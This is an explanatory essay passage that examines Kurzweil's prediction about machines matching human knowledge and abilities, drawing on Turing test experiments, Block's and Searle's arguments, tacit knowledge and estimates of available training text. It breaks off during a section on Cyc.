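# Will machines that hold all human knowledge match human pattern recognition, problem solving and moral intelligence within decades?

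## The prediction and what it claims

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil (2005) predicted that within several decades information technology would “encompass all human knowledge and proficiency”. He said this would ultimately include the brain's ability to recognise patterns and solve problems, and its emotional and moral intelligence. He presented the prediction on page 8 as the thesis that the rest of the book would defend.

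Kurzweil is an American inventor who has worked on artificial intelligence (AI) since the early 1960s. His inventions include the first print-to-speech reading machine for the blind and the first large-vocabulary speech recognition software on the market, according to HumanX's speaker biography, *Ray Kurzweil*. A 2025 book review from the Cato Institute notes that he holds the US National Medal of Technology and Innovation and works at Google as a principal researcher and “AI visionary”. By his own account, he realised in the 1970s that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, so he began to model how quickly processors, memory and communications were improving and to design for the hardware he expected a few years later.

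The "Singularity" of the title is his name for a future period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly, and people and machines merge. He expects it around 2045. The sentence on page 8 is about machines that match human intelligence, which have to come first. He bases the timing on the law of accelerating returns, the thesis that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. AI Impacts' summary of the book, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, traces the 2045 date largely to extrapolation from hardware.

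He wrote the sentence as a reply to sceptics. Just before it, he recalls that the chess champion Garry Kasparov scorned computer chess in 1992 and lost to a machine five years later, and lists other jobs that computers had taken on by 2005, such as reading electrocardiograms and landing aircraft. He complains that sceptics will always point to whatever machines still do badly and claim that only humans will ever do it well. Such sceptics would probably fall back on emotional and moral intelligence, which may be why he names them.

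### Five things and a date

The parts of the prediction could come true separately. A search engine over a complete library would hold an enormous amount of human knowledge without being able to solve problems. The computer that beat Kasparov could solve very hard problems, but only in chess.

Kurzweil uses "pattern recognition" to mean picking out what stays constant in varying data, as people do when they recognise a face in bad light or a word in an unfamiliar accent. Problem solving, in the ordinary sense, is finding a way to a goal without a ready routine. He describes emotional intelligence as the ability to understand emotion and respond to it appropriately. He does not define moral intelligence in the opening chapter, which is a real gap because people disagree about what good moral judgement looks like, but not about who won a chess game.

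The date is vague too. “Several” decades from 2005 could mean three, ending in 2035, or four, ending in 2045. “Ultimately” could mean that the brain's abilities arrive last within those decades, or that the decades apply only to knowledge and everyday proficiency and the abilities follow at some later time that he does not state. On the second reading, no failure by 2045 could refute the part about moral intelligence.

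The stricter interpretation fits the rest of the chapter better. Kurzweil expects computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. In that test, a judge exchanges text with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Kurzweil treats a pass as a sign of intelligence indistinguishable from a human's.

### Containing the abilities or producing them

The prediction has another ambiguity, which matters more than the date. The *inclusive reading* is that information technology will come to contain both human knowledge and the human abilities, by whatever route. The stronger *causal reading* is that it will gain the abilities by taking in the knowledge. A hospital that buys a medical library and hires a surgeon has both medical knowledge and surgical skill, but it does not follow that reading the library would turn someone into a surgeon.

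Different evidence bears on each reading. A machine that learned to solve problems entirely by trial and error would help fulfil the inclusive reading but would not support the causal one. If knowledge produces ability, as the causal reading claims, then collecting more and better records should keep making machines more capable. If it does not, a machine could absorb everything ever written down and still lack some of the abilities on the list, and its builders would have to find another source for them.

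Kurzweil's wording favours the inclusive reading, because to encompass something is to contain it. His list of principles on pages 25 to 29 also favours it. In that list, the human abilities come from two lines of work. Engineers build hardware with the computing capacity of the brain, while researchers scan the brain at ever finer resolution, work out how each region operates and turn the results into software. He reported that researchers already had models or simulations of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He argues that combining the hardware and the software produces a machine with human intelligence.

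Kurzweil counts knowledge as a strength of machines. Computers store billions of facts exactly, copy their knowledge to one another far faster than people can talk, and will have access through the internet to all human and machine knowledge. He expects these strengths to be formidable when combined with human ones, but he does not claim that the human strengths follow from them. The table shows how the list of principles treats each part of the prediction.

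| Part of the prediction | Treatment in the list of principles | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Machines gain access to all of it and master it | None of its own |
| Pattern recognition | A strength of the brain's parallel, self-organising design, which software will model | End of the 2020s, through the Turing test |
| Problem solving | No entry under that name; the nearest is the use of mental models for “what-if” experiments | End of the 2020s, through the Turing test |
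| Emotional intelligence | Future machines will understand and master it | None |
| Moral intelligence | No entry | None |

Kurzweil counts among human strengths the ability to infer principles from experience, including what people learn through language. So he gives reading a role in learning for a mind that can already draw inferences, but he does not suggest that reading could build such a mind.

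On morality, he says in an imagined dialogue near the end of the chapter that he expects the intelligence of the Singularity to feel great respect for its biological heritage. He does not explain how machines would come to behave that way.

### Reading first

Large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, reversed the order that Kurzweil had laid out. Seeing why takes a few basic concepts.

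A *neural network* is a program in which many simple units pass numbers to one another along weighted connections. Its adjustable numbers, mostly those weights, are its *parameters*. Training, rather than a programmer, sets their values. For each training example, the program measures how far its output is from the target and shifts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. The design is loosely based on neurons, but its builders did not need to scan a brain and copy it.

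A *large language model* is a neural network that learns to predict text. It works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a sequence. Leading models use a network design called the transformer, which came from the research group Google Brain (*Generative AI vs. AGI*, 2023).

In *pre-training*, the first stage, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of recorded material. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 1.39 when *p* is 0.25 and about 0.11 when *p* is 0.9. Training changes the parameters to lower the average penalty.

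Developers usually then train the model to follow instructions and solve tasks. Much of this training is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rewards successful attempts, and training makes the steps behind them more likely. The model does not need a human example to imitate. Developers can also build an *agent* around a model, a system that pursues a goal over many steps, uses tools such as a web browser, and acts on the results. Researchers compare systems with one another or with people using *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

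The causal reading became a serious claim because pre-training only teaches a model to predict the record, yet the resulting models could perform tasks. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil cites GPT-4 and Gemini, language models from OpenAI and Google, for turning plain instructions into computer code. He also notes that AI systems were writing essays and passing bar exams. In the 2005 plan, a machine would have acquired something like a brain before it read everything, but with these models the reading came first.

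This might work because people produce text by thinking, so text carries traces of their thinking. A model can finish “Paris is the capital of” from memory, but it cannot recall the answer to a sum that nobody has written down before. The surest way to predict that answer is to have a procedure for adding. Training a model to predict a wide enough range of text may therefore build procedures as well as a store of facts.

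A model can often predict well by simpler means. A commenter on the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, compared such a model to an actor, who can recite a mathematical genius's lines without being a genius. The commenter added that the more text goes into training, the more likely a model is to have memorised its answer. Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to tell where an ability came from. When a model trained on text and then by reinforcement learning solves a problem, its success counts towards the inclusive reading straight away, but the ability may come as much from practice as from the text.

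*Generative AI vs. AGI* takes the middle position that language models could form significant parts of a system with human-level general intelligence, provided that the system also incorporates other ideas. This is compatible with the inclusive reading, but it makes the causal reading half true at most. The paper's judgement is about the models of 2023.

Kurzweil has not obviously moved to the causal reading. In the introduction to the 2024 book, he credits better algorithms and "big data" with bringing breakthroughs sooner than experts expected, so recorded material now plays a part in his account. But he still calls the amount of computing power that a dollar buys the most important trend. The Cato Institute review summarises his account of the neural-network approach as one in which networks get their intelligence from their structure and not from their content, which is close to the opposite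 of the causal reading.

### The prediction restated

Kurzweil now usually puts the prediction in terms of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. AGI has no agreed definition, so a forecast of it means little until the forecaster says which tasks the system must do and which people it must match.

In a radio interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), Kurzweil said he had predicted in 1999 that computers would pass the Turing test and reach AGI by 2029. He described AGI as a computer that can do basically anything a human can. He stood by the 2029 date, though he thought it would probably happen sooner, and still predicted the Singularity for 2045. He repeated the 2029 date for AGI at a conference in Barcelona in March 2025, according to a collection of transcripts titled *Ray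 Kurzweil*. In April 2026 he told an audience in San Francisco that AGI would certainly arrive by 2029 at the latest, Cha reported in *커즈와일 “2032년 이후 노화 사망 사라질 것”* for the Korean newspaper Kookmin Ilbo.

Kurzweil's date has stayed the same, but his standard for human-level AI has varied. In a passage of the 2024 book that the bookseller Ex Libris reproduces, he argues that a machine able to pass the Turing test would have to hide some of its ability, because solving any mathematical problem instantly would reveal that it was a machine. AI at that level would therefore already exceed the best humans in most fields. In a podcast of October 2024, also among the transcripts in *Ray Kurzweil*, he went further and expected AI to equal or beat any human at whatever that human can do. If a summary of another podcast, Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*, is accurate, he has also set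 AGI above the Turing test, because the test only matches an ordinary person while AGI requires expertise in thousands of fields. Commenters on Marcus's newsletter attribute a much lower standard to him, which is that AI can perform any cognitive task an educated human can, leaving out excellence in poetry. Two people could therefore disagree in 2029 about whether the same system proved him right, even if each used a definition associated with him.

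Unlike the 2005 sentence, these versions give a firm year, omit the word "ultimately" and don't mention emotional or moral intelligence. A computer that could literally do anything a human can would be able to comfort a grieving friend and turn down a bribe, but one that could perform any cognitive task an educated human can might not be able to do either.

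## What it takes to replicate a human ability

The claim that a machine recognises faces as well as people do could mean four things, each stronger than the last. *Equal results* means that the machine scores as well as human volunteers on the same photographs. *Equal range* means that it also copes with unfamiliar cases as people do, such as an old classmate seen in bad light after thirty years, now with a beard. *Same mechanism* means that it gets from the image to the name by the processes the brain uses. *Felt experience* means that seeing a familiar face feels like something to the machine, as it does to a person.

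The evidence needed to show that a machine has replicated a human ability depends on whether the claim is about results, range, mechanism or felt experience. A scored test can show that a machine's results equal people's. Showing that it handles the same range of cases requires testing it on cases it has not met before, and because nobody can try them all, a new failure can always turn up. To show that it uses the same mechanism, researchers would have to understand both the machine and the brain well enough to compare them. There is no agreed test for felt experience.

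### The Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test he called the imitation game. Judges exchange messages with a person and a machine, each trying to appear human, and the machine passes if judges cannot reliably tell the two apart. Judges see only the messages, so the test measures results. They may bring up any subject, so it can also test the machine's range, but only across the subjects they raise.

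Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure was a forecast about machines, not the pass mark for his test.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the three-party Turing test with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each game the judge chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. The final analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

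OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B each played under two sets of instructions. One set told the model little more than to convince the judge that it was human, and the other added a persona. For comparison, the researchers included GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple keyword rules. The table gives the share of games in which the judge took the AI system for the human.

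| System | Undergraduates | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa, persona | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa, minimal instructions | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instructions | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, minimal instructions | 17% | 25% |

Across both groups, judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human in 73% of games, more often than they picked the real people it played against. They picked LLaMa with the persona in 56%. Jones and Bergen concluded that both models pass the Turing test when given a persona.

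The persona was a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who mostly replied in fewer than five words and knew little about the world. Kurzweil had expected a machine that could pass to hide some of its ability, and these instructions had roughly that effect. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something that any AI should know was among the more reliable signs that a witness was human. The result is therefore strong evidence about casual conversation but weak evidence about problem solving. Jones and Bergen describe the test as one of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence.

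The closest to an outside replication is *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), which reports that a language model passed in Finnish. The study was small, with 66 people registered, and each participant was judge and respondent at the same time. Speech may be harder for machines. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of spoken dialogue, human judges judged correctly about 73% of the time.

Software can also pick up differences that people miss. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automated judges 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiment. The original human judges were right in 55% of these pairs, and in only 40% when the AI had a persona. GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting AI text, was right in 89%. The models' messages therefore still differed statistically from people's, so a pass means that the particular people judging could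 not tell the difference.

### The wager for 2029

Kurzweil has staked money on a much harder version. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Under Kapor and Kurzweil's *Bet 1* (2002), the $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002) sets out rules for a test with three judges, three human "foils" and one computer. Each judge interviews each candidate by text for two hours, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviewing, and a full session has at least three trials. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two foils.

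Two hours is 24 times as long as a game in Jones and Bergen's study. In that time, a judge could teach the candidate an invented game and test an hour later what the candidate remembered. Extra time may not help an unskilled judge much, though. Hager and colleagues found no simple link between the length of a conversation and how easy it was to classify, although all their conversations came from five-minute games.

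The bet still appears to be open. Kurzweil did not claim victory in 2014 when others announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test. He found the chatbot lacking and expected a long run of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). Users of the forecasting site Metaculus have put the chance of a pass under the wager's rules at 85%, in response to Barnett's question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020).

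### A machine with every reply on file

The philosopher Ned Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that even a perfect score on a conversation test of any fixed length would not prove that a machine is intelligent. He imagined programmers who list every conversation that someone could type in an hour, keep those in which one party always replies sensibly, and record them on tape. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge replies, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on until the hour is up. Block thinks this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

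To see how large the tape would be, Block starts from an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. He supposes, admittedly arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. With 10¹⁵ choices for each sentence, the number of conversations is

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block also describes a smaller machine that stores one reply to each thing the judge might say. Only the judge's 50 sentences can then vary, so the machine needs about 10⁷⁵⁰ entries. Even a chat with four sentences from the judge would need around 10⁶⁰. Real small talk is shorter and more predictable, so, as Block acknowledges, a smaller store and a few tricks might fool many judges.

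The usual reply to Block is that a machine that cannot exist does not threaten the Turing test. One of his critics, writing in *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), answered him with a paper called "There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines". Block's defence is that he was attacking a definition of intelligence. If intelligence is defined as the capacity to reply sensibly, a single unintelligent machine with that capacity refutes the definition, even if nobody could build it. Critics can add that an intelligent system must not need an impossible amount of storage, but this concedes Block's point that intelligence depends on what happens inside the machine.

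Block can be right about what intelligence is while his critics are right about what passing the Turing test would be evidence for. A machine that already has the answers stored can score well without the ability being tested, so its high score means little. But no store could cover open-ended conversation, so a real machine that keeps replying well to remarks nobody anticipated must be working out at least some of its replies.

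### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle went further than Block in an argument he published in 1980. His target was every computer program, including ones that calculate their replies. He imagines himself in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes back answers that a native speaker could have written, without understanding a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning roughly as follows:

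1. If running the right program is enough for understanding, then some program would give an understanding of Chinese to anything that ran it.
2. Searle could run any program for Chinese without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So running the right program is not enough for understanding.

Searle gave a more general version in 1984:

1. Programs work only on the form of symbols (syntax).
2. Human minds have contents, which are about things (semantics).
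3. Syntax by itself is not enough for semantics.
4. So programs by themselves are not enough for minds.

He uses the room to support the third premise.

Kurzweil answered Searle's Chinese room argument in a chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, which the website LifeArchitect reposts in *Responses to contrarianism in AI*. His main point is that the man in the room is only the central processor of a larger system. The understanding, he says, is spread across the program and the billions of notes the man would need to make, just as Kurzweil understands English although none of his neurons do. He also thinks Searle contradicts himself by describing a system that answers any question convincingly and then denying that it understands. Kurzweil says that a simple table of answers could not produce such convincing replies, and that a program able to do so would have to be about as complex as a brain.

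Searle replied to the point about the larger system that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and would still not know what the symbols meant. In a 1999 exchange with Kurzweil in The New York Review of Books, he added that a pocket calculator produces answers to arithmetic problems as well as he does, but without the conscious thoughts he has while solving them.

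Kurzweil's comparison with neurons is a good answer to the original argument, because a whole can have abilities that its parts lack. The charge of contradiction is weaker because it assumes that convincing answers guarantee understanding, which is the point in dispute. Searle's version in which he memorises the program doesn't settle the matter either. Some philosophers, including Block, reply that the memorised program could amount to a second mind in the same head, which understands Chinese even though Searle does not.

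Kurzweil concedes that we can learn nothing from Searle's Chinese room about whether a machine would be conscious. Even if Searle is right, a machine could meet the standards of equal results and equal range, because he allows that its answers might be perfect. His argument is about whether anything in the machine understands those answers.

### Which human?

Whether a machine matches human ability also depends on which people it is compared with. Suppose an average adult can name 80 out of 100 faces in a test, a trained border officer 90, and the best person in the world 98. A machine that names 85 has matched human face recognition if the standard is the average adult, but not if it is the officer or the best person.

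Similarly, in Jones and Bergen's experiment, GPT-4.5 with minimal instructions did significantly worse than chance against the undergraduates, who could usually pick out a fellow student. Its score against the online workers was not significantly below chance. The researchers suggest that the students may have benefited from shared knowledge, such as slang and lunch spots on campus.

Judging Kurzweil's claim requires more than one standard. "All human knowledge and proficiency" includes what chess champions and heart surgeons know and can do, so a machine has to match experts there, and on a literal reading the best person in every field. The rest of his sentence describes abilities of the human brain in general. A person of ordinary competence can read a friend's mood, so it would be odd to deny that a machine had this ability because a gifted therapist did better. For problems that take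 training even to attempt, the fair comparison is with people who work on them. The wager also sensibly bars the humans from having machine help, whether from a computer or a brain implant.

The prediction does not require machines to work the way brains do. Kurzweil planned to copy the brain's methods, but a machine could have the same abilities without using those methods. Block similarly imagines Martians whose minds work very differently from ours, and says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason alone.

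| Part of the prediction | Standard it needs | Human yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Equal results | Experts in each field |
| Pattern recognition | Equal range, including learning new patterns from few examples | A competent adult |
| Problem solving | Equal range | People who work on such problems |
| Emotional intelligence | Equal range; managing emotions of its own might also need felt experience | A competent adult |
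| Moral intelligence | Equal range, in conduct as well as judgement | A competent adult |

Holding knowledge requires the least of a machine, because a reference work can hold a fact without being able to use it. To match human pattern recognition, problem solving and moral intelligence, a machine must handle as wide a range of cases as people do, because people use these abilities mostly on cases they have not met before. Philosophers disagree about whether a moral agent must also be able to feel. If it must, handling that range of cases would not be enough for moral intelligence.

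## What "all human knowledge" includes

Kurzweil wrote "proficiency" as well as "knowledge", so his prediction covers what people can do as well as what they can state. That makes it much harder to fulfil. Someone can learn from a single sentence that water boils at 100 °C at sea level, but not how to swim.

*Explicit knowledge* is knowledge that someone has put into words, numbers, images or other records. *Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that people use but have not stated, and perhaps cannot state. How much a machine could take in from records depends on how much human knowledge is explicit, and on whether people could make the rest explicit.

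### Facts and skills

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is true. He rejected the view that skill is a matter of knowing facts, which he called the "intellectualist legend". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out his arguments, the most famous of which is a regress. If acting intelligently always required considering some relevant fact first, nobody could begin to act, because people can consider a fact intelligently or stupidly, and doing that intelligently would require considering another fact, and so on for ever. Ryle also pointed out that no set of truths would turn a stupid player into a clever one.

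In response to Ryle's regress argument, defenders of the view he attacked argue that people often act on what they know without considering it, as when someone leaving a room turns the doorknob automatically. Noë (2005) replies in *Against intellectualism* that people may consider what they know unconsciously, so our failure to notice this is little proof that it doesn't happen.

In 2001 the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing that after all. Their case starts from grammar:

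1. "Mary knows how to play the piano" has the same form as "Mary knows where her piano is". In both, a question follows the word "knows".
2. Knowing where the piano is means knowing a proposition that answers the question "Where is the piano?"
3. So knowing how to play means knowing a proposition that answers the question "How could I play?" Mary knows, of some way of playing, that it is a way she could play.

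The obvious objection is that someone can know the relevant proposition and still lack the skill. A swimming instructor can point at a swimmer and truthfully tell a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner now knows the proposition but still cannot swim. Stanley and Williamson reply that the beginner must grasp the way of swimming under a "practical mode of presentation", which watching from the poolside does not provide. Critics find this notion obscure, and some suspect that it reintroduces know-how under another name. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that such modes cannot solve the problem. The grammatical argument is also less secure outside English. French speakers say "Marie sait nager", literally "Marie knows to swim", with no word for "how".

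Stanley and Williamson also argue against equating know-how with ability. They say that a master pianist who loses both arms can no longer play but still knows how. Noë replies that, like a pianist without a piano, she keeps the ability but lacks the conditions for using it. He adds that as the years pass it becomes less natural to say she still knows how to play, and that her brain may reorganise in ways that destroy the skill.

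Which side is right matters little for recording knowledge, because even if the swimmer's skill is knowledge of a proposition, she grasps that proposition in a way that a reader of the same words does not. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese, who defends Stanley and Williamson's side, compares a practical grasp of a task to a computer program, which breaks the task into steps that the system running it can already perform. If she is right, someone could write a skill down, but only for a particular kind of performer. For example, a program for a robot arm with seven joints would not help an arm with three, or a human swimmer.

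### Knowledge nobody has written down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi established tacit knowledge as a subject of study. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face among thousands, for example, without being able to explain how.

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), divided tacit knowledge according to why it stays unstated. People could state *relational* tacit knowledge but have not done so, because it is secret, because nobody asked, or because they don't realise that others lack it. Collins had seen this in the 1970s among physicists trying to build a new type of laser. He found that none succeeded from written sources alone, and that they needed contact with someone who had already built one.

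*Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on the body. A physicist can write equations for balancing a bicycle, and an engineer can use them to build a robot that rides one, but a child on a bicycle cannot use them. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society. Cycling through traffic requires a feel for who gives way to whom, which differs from city to city and changes over time. Collins thought that people acquire it only by taking part in social life. But people write a great deal about how to behave, so some of this knowledge is recorded.

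Human knowledge also includes more mundane facts, which the economist Friedrich Hayek called knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place" in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). For example, a shipping agent makes a living by knowing which steamer is about to sail half empty. He could easily tell someone, but the information would be worthless by the following week. Hayek argued that no central planner could gather all such knowledge, because it is scattered among millions of people and quickly goes out of date.

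| Kind of knowledge | Example | Could people record it? | Have they? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | The boiling point of water | Yes | Very many, unevenly across subjects and languages |
| Relational tacit | An unpublished trick for getting a laser to work | Yes, once someone asks or notices | In patches |
| Somatic tacit | Balancing a bicycle | The movements, yes; instructions that replace practice, probably not | Some, in films and measurements |
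| Collective tacit | Who gives way at a busy junction | In part, and the record needs constant updating | In part, scattered through what people write |
| Time and place | Which ship has space today | Yes, but it soon loses its value | Often, though mostly in private systems |

Kurzweil expects the Singularity to merge "the vast knowledge embedded in our own brains" with technology, so he does not assume that all knowledge must pass through writing. Such a merger might eventually include knowledge that people cannot put into words. Until then, machines depend on what people have recorded or on learning for themselves.

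### How much people have recorded

*Books of the world, stand up and be counted!* (Taycher, 2010) put the number of books in the world at 129,864,880. Google, which was trying to scan them all, started with close to a billion records from more than 150 libraries, catalogues and commercial suppliers. Merging duplicates reduced these to about 210 million items, of which about 146 million were printed and bound. Taycher then subtracted an estimated 16 million volumes of serials and government documents.

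The total is less exact than it looks, because it changed each time Google repeated the calculation. It also counts each edition as a separate book, even a hardback and a paperback of the same text, so there are far fewer distinct works. On the other hand, it excludes serials, including the bound journals where scientists publish most of their findings.

If an average book has 100,000 words, which is only a guess, these books together contain about 13 trillion words, or about 16 trillion tokens at the usual rate of 0.8 English words per token. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens.

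The web holds much more text. The standard estimate comes from a team led by the research institute Epoch AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, calculated the size of the part that search engines index by multiplying the number of pages by the average length of a page. With their central values, the sum is

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes per page ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

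A simulation that allows for the uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of this text is of low quality. The researchers think that developers can use 10% to 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without much loss of performance. They also treat training on the same text several times as equivalent to having up to five times as much text.

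*Will we run out of data?* (2024), the team's summary of its revised results, puts the effective stock at around 300 trillion tokens after both adjustments, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That figure counts the same text more than once, so the amount of distinct, usable text is smaller.

### When the text runs out

The team also forecasts when a single training run would use the whole effective stock. In 2024 the largest training sets contained about 10 trillion tokens and were growing about 2.4-fold a year. They would have to grow thirtyfold to reach 300 trillion, which would take about four years at that rate (2.4⁴ ≈ 33). This rough calculation gives 2028. The full forecast has the same median, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

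Developers would use up the stock of text sooner by "overtraining", which means training a smaller model on more text so that it is cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that overtraining by a factor of five would use up the stock by 2027, and by a factor of 100 as early as 2025.

The first version of the forecast, in 2022, was that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Two findings then raised the estimate of the available text. Carefully filtered web pages were better training material than collections of books and papers, which increased the stock about fivefold, and training on the same text repeatedly did little harm, which increased it by another factor of two to five. The date moved by four years because researchers learned to filter web pages better, so it could easily move again.

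Researchers in 2026 still rely on this work. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites it for the expectation that good public text will run out within a few years, and adds that computing power is growing faster than the supply of data. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) notes that the gains from repeating data typically diminish after about four passes.

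The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a much lower figure of about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text, with training sets already approaching that limit. Llama 3 had used 15 trillion tokens two years earlier, so the report's figure must refer to a narrower class of text. It matches the Epoch team's original 2022 estimate, before the allowance for filtered web pages and repetition.

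Elon Musk has claimed that AI developers have already used up all human data. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disputes this and points out that developers built almost all of their models with data from the public web. Even a model trained on every public page would miss whatever people keep private or never write down.

### What the public record leaves out

Private text is the largest measured omission. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and messaging services such as WhatsApp each hold about a quadrillion tokens, roughly twice as much as the indexed web. They doubt that developers will use much of it, because training on people's messages would violate their privacy, the quality is probably low, and competing companies own different parts of it. Even using all of it would delay the shortage of training text by only about a year and a half.

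Most of those messages are presumably about everyday matters such as dinner plans. Company records are a more serious loss, because they include engineers' test results, repair histories and the reasons behind past decisions. They also contain much of the knowledge of particular times and places that interested Hayek.

Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages also have little or no presence on the web. Speakers of a small unwritten language may know how to use a local plant as medicine or where to find water in a drought, and this knowledge may not be written down in any language. Oral traditions also include songs, family histories and methods of navigation that people learn by taking part. Anthropologists have transcribed some of these, but a transcript rarely conveys when a song is appropriate or how a navigator feels the swell under a canoe. If the last person who knows a tradition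 dies before anyone records it, no later technology can recover it.

Failures also tend to go unpublished. A chemist who tries 40 sets of conditions may publish only the one that worked, although the other 39 would save somebody else months of effort. These gaps can also mislead readers. Suppose 20 teams test a useless drug, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive. On average one team will get a positive result, and if only that team publishes, every published study of the drug will be favourable. Psychologists call this the file-drawer problem, because the unpublished studies stay in researchers' file drawers.

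### Why "all" keeps moving

Nobody could finish collecting all human knowledge, because people learn new things every day. Some of what they have recorded is also wrong. Until 1956, biology textbooks stated that human cells have 48 chromosomes, but the correct number is 46. A complete library contains both numbers, so a machine that holds its contents needs a way to determine which is right. Sometimes the newer source is correct. In other cases experts still disagree, and on moral questions people disagree even about whether a correct answer exists.

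The record therefore differs from human knowledge. It omits most skills and local knowledge, and it includes many falsehoods, which philosophers would not count as knowledge.

A test that compares machines with experts in each field would therefore have to set a date and check whether the machines also know which older claims those experts had rejected by then. The fields would have to include trades and crafts as well as academic subjects. The test could reasonably leave out most knowledge of particular times and places, such as what is in every stranger's fridge, because no human expert has it.

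### What is growing exponentially?

Kurzweil also maintains that human knowledge is growing exponentially. In the opening chapter he says data show accelerating growth in the amount of knowledge, as in the size of the economy, but he doesn't give a unit for knowledge there. Exponential growth in the simplest sense is growth by a constant percentage, which can be very slow, so we learn little from the claim without a unit and a rate.

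One candidate is the volume of text. Villalobos and colleagues assume that the indexed web grows by between 0% and 10% a year. At 10% it would double about every seven years, and at 2% about every 35. Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade, possibly because old pages disappear about as fast as new ones arrive.

The amount of text is a poor measure of knowledge. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36.5 trillion a year. By the earlier guess about the length of a book, that is nearly three times the number of words in all the books Taycher counted. It doesn't follow that humanity was gaining nearly three times the knowledge in those books every year.

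Counting discoveries would be closer to what people mean by knowledge, but people don't agree on how to do it. The germ theory of disease could count as one discovery or as thousands. Counting what people can now do, such as the diseases they can cure, has the same problem and would partly measure wealth and equipment.

When Kurzweil first mentions the growth of knowledge, he is arguing that the brain takes in new information too slowly to keep up. The volume of recorded information does suit that argument. Even worthless text counts, because a person has to spend time reading a bad paper to find out that it is bad.

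## How machines take in knowledge and how much they keep

The most direct way to give a machine knowledge is to type it in. In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started a project called Cyc to do this for common sense. His earlier programs had searched for mathematical ideas using rules of thumb. They made promising discoveries at first but found fewer as they exhausted their rules, which convinced him that a machine needs a broad base of knowledge.

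In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) proposed the Knowledge Principle, which holds that a program must know a great deal about its world to perform a complex task well. They added that in unexpected situations it must also fall back on more general knowledge and draw analogies with specific facts from distant fields.

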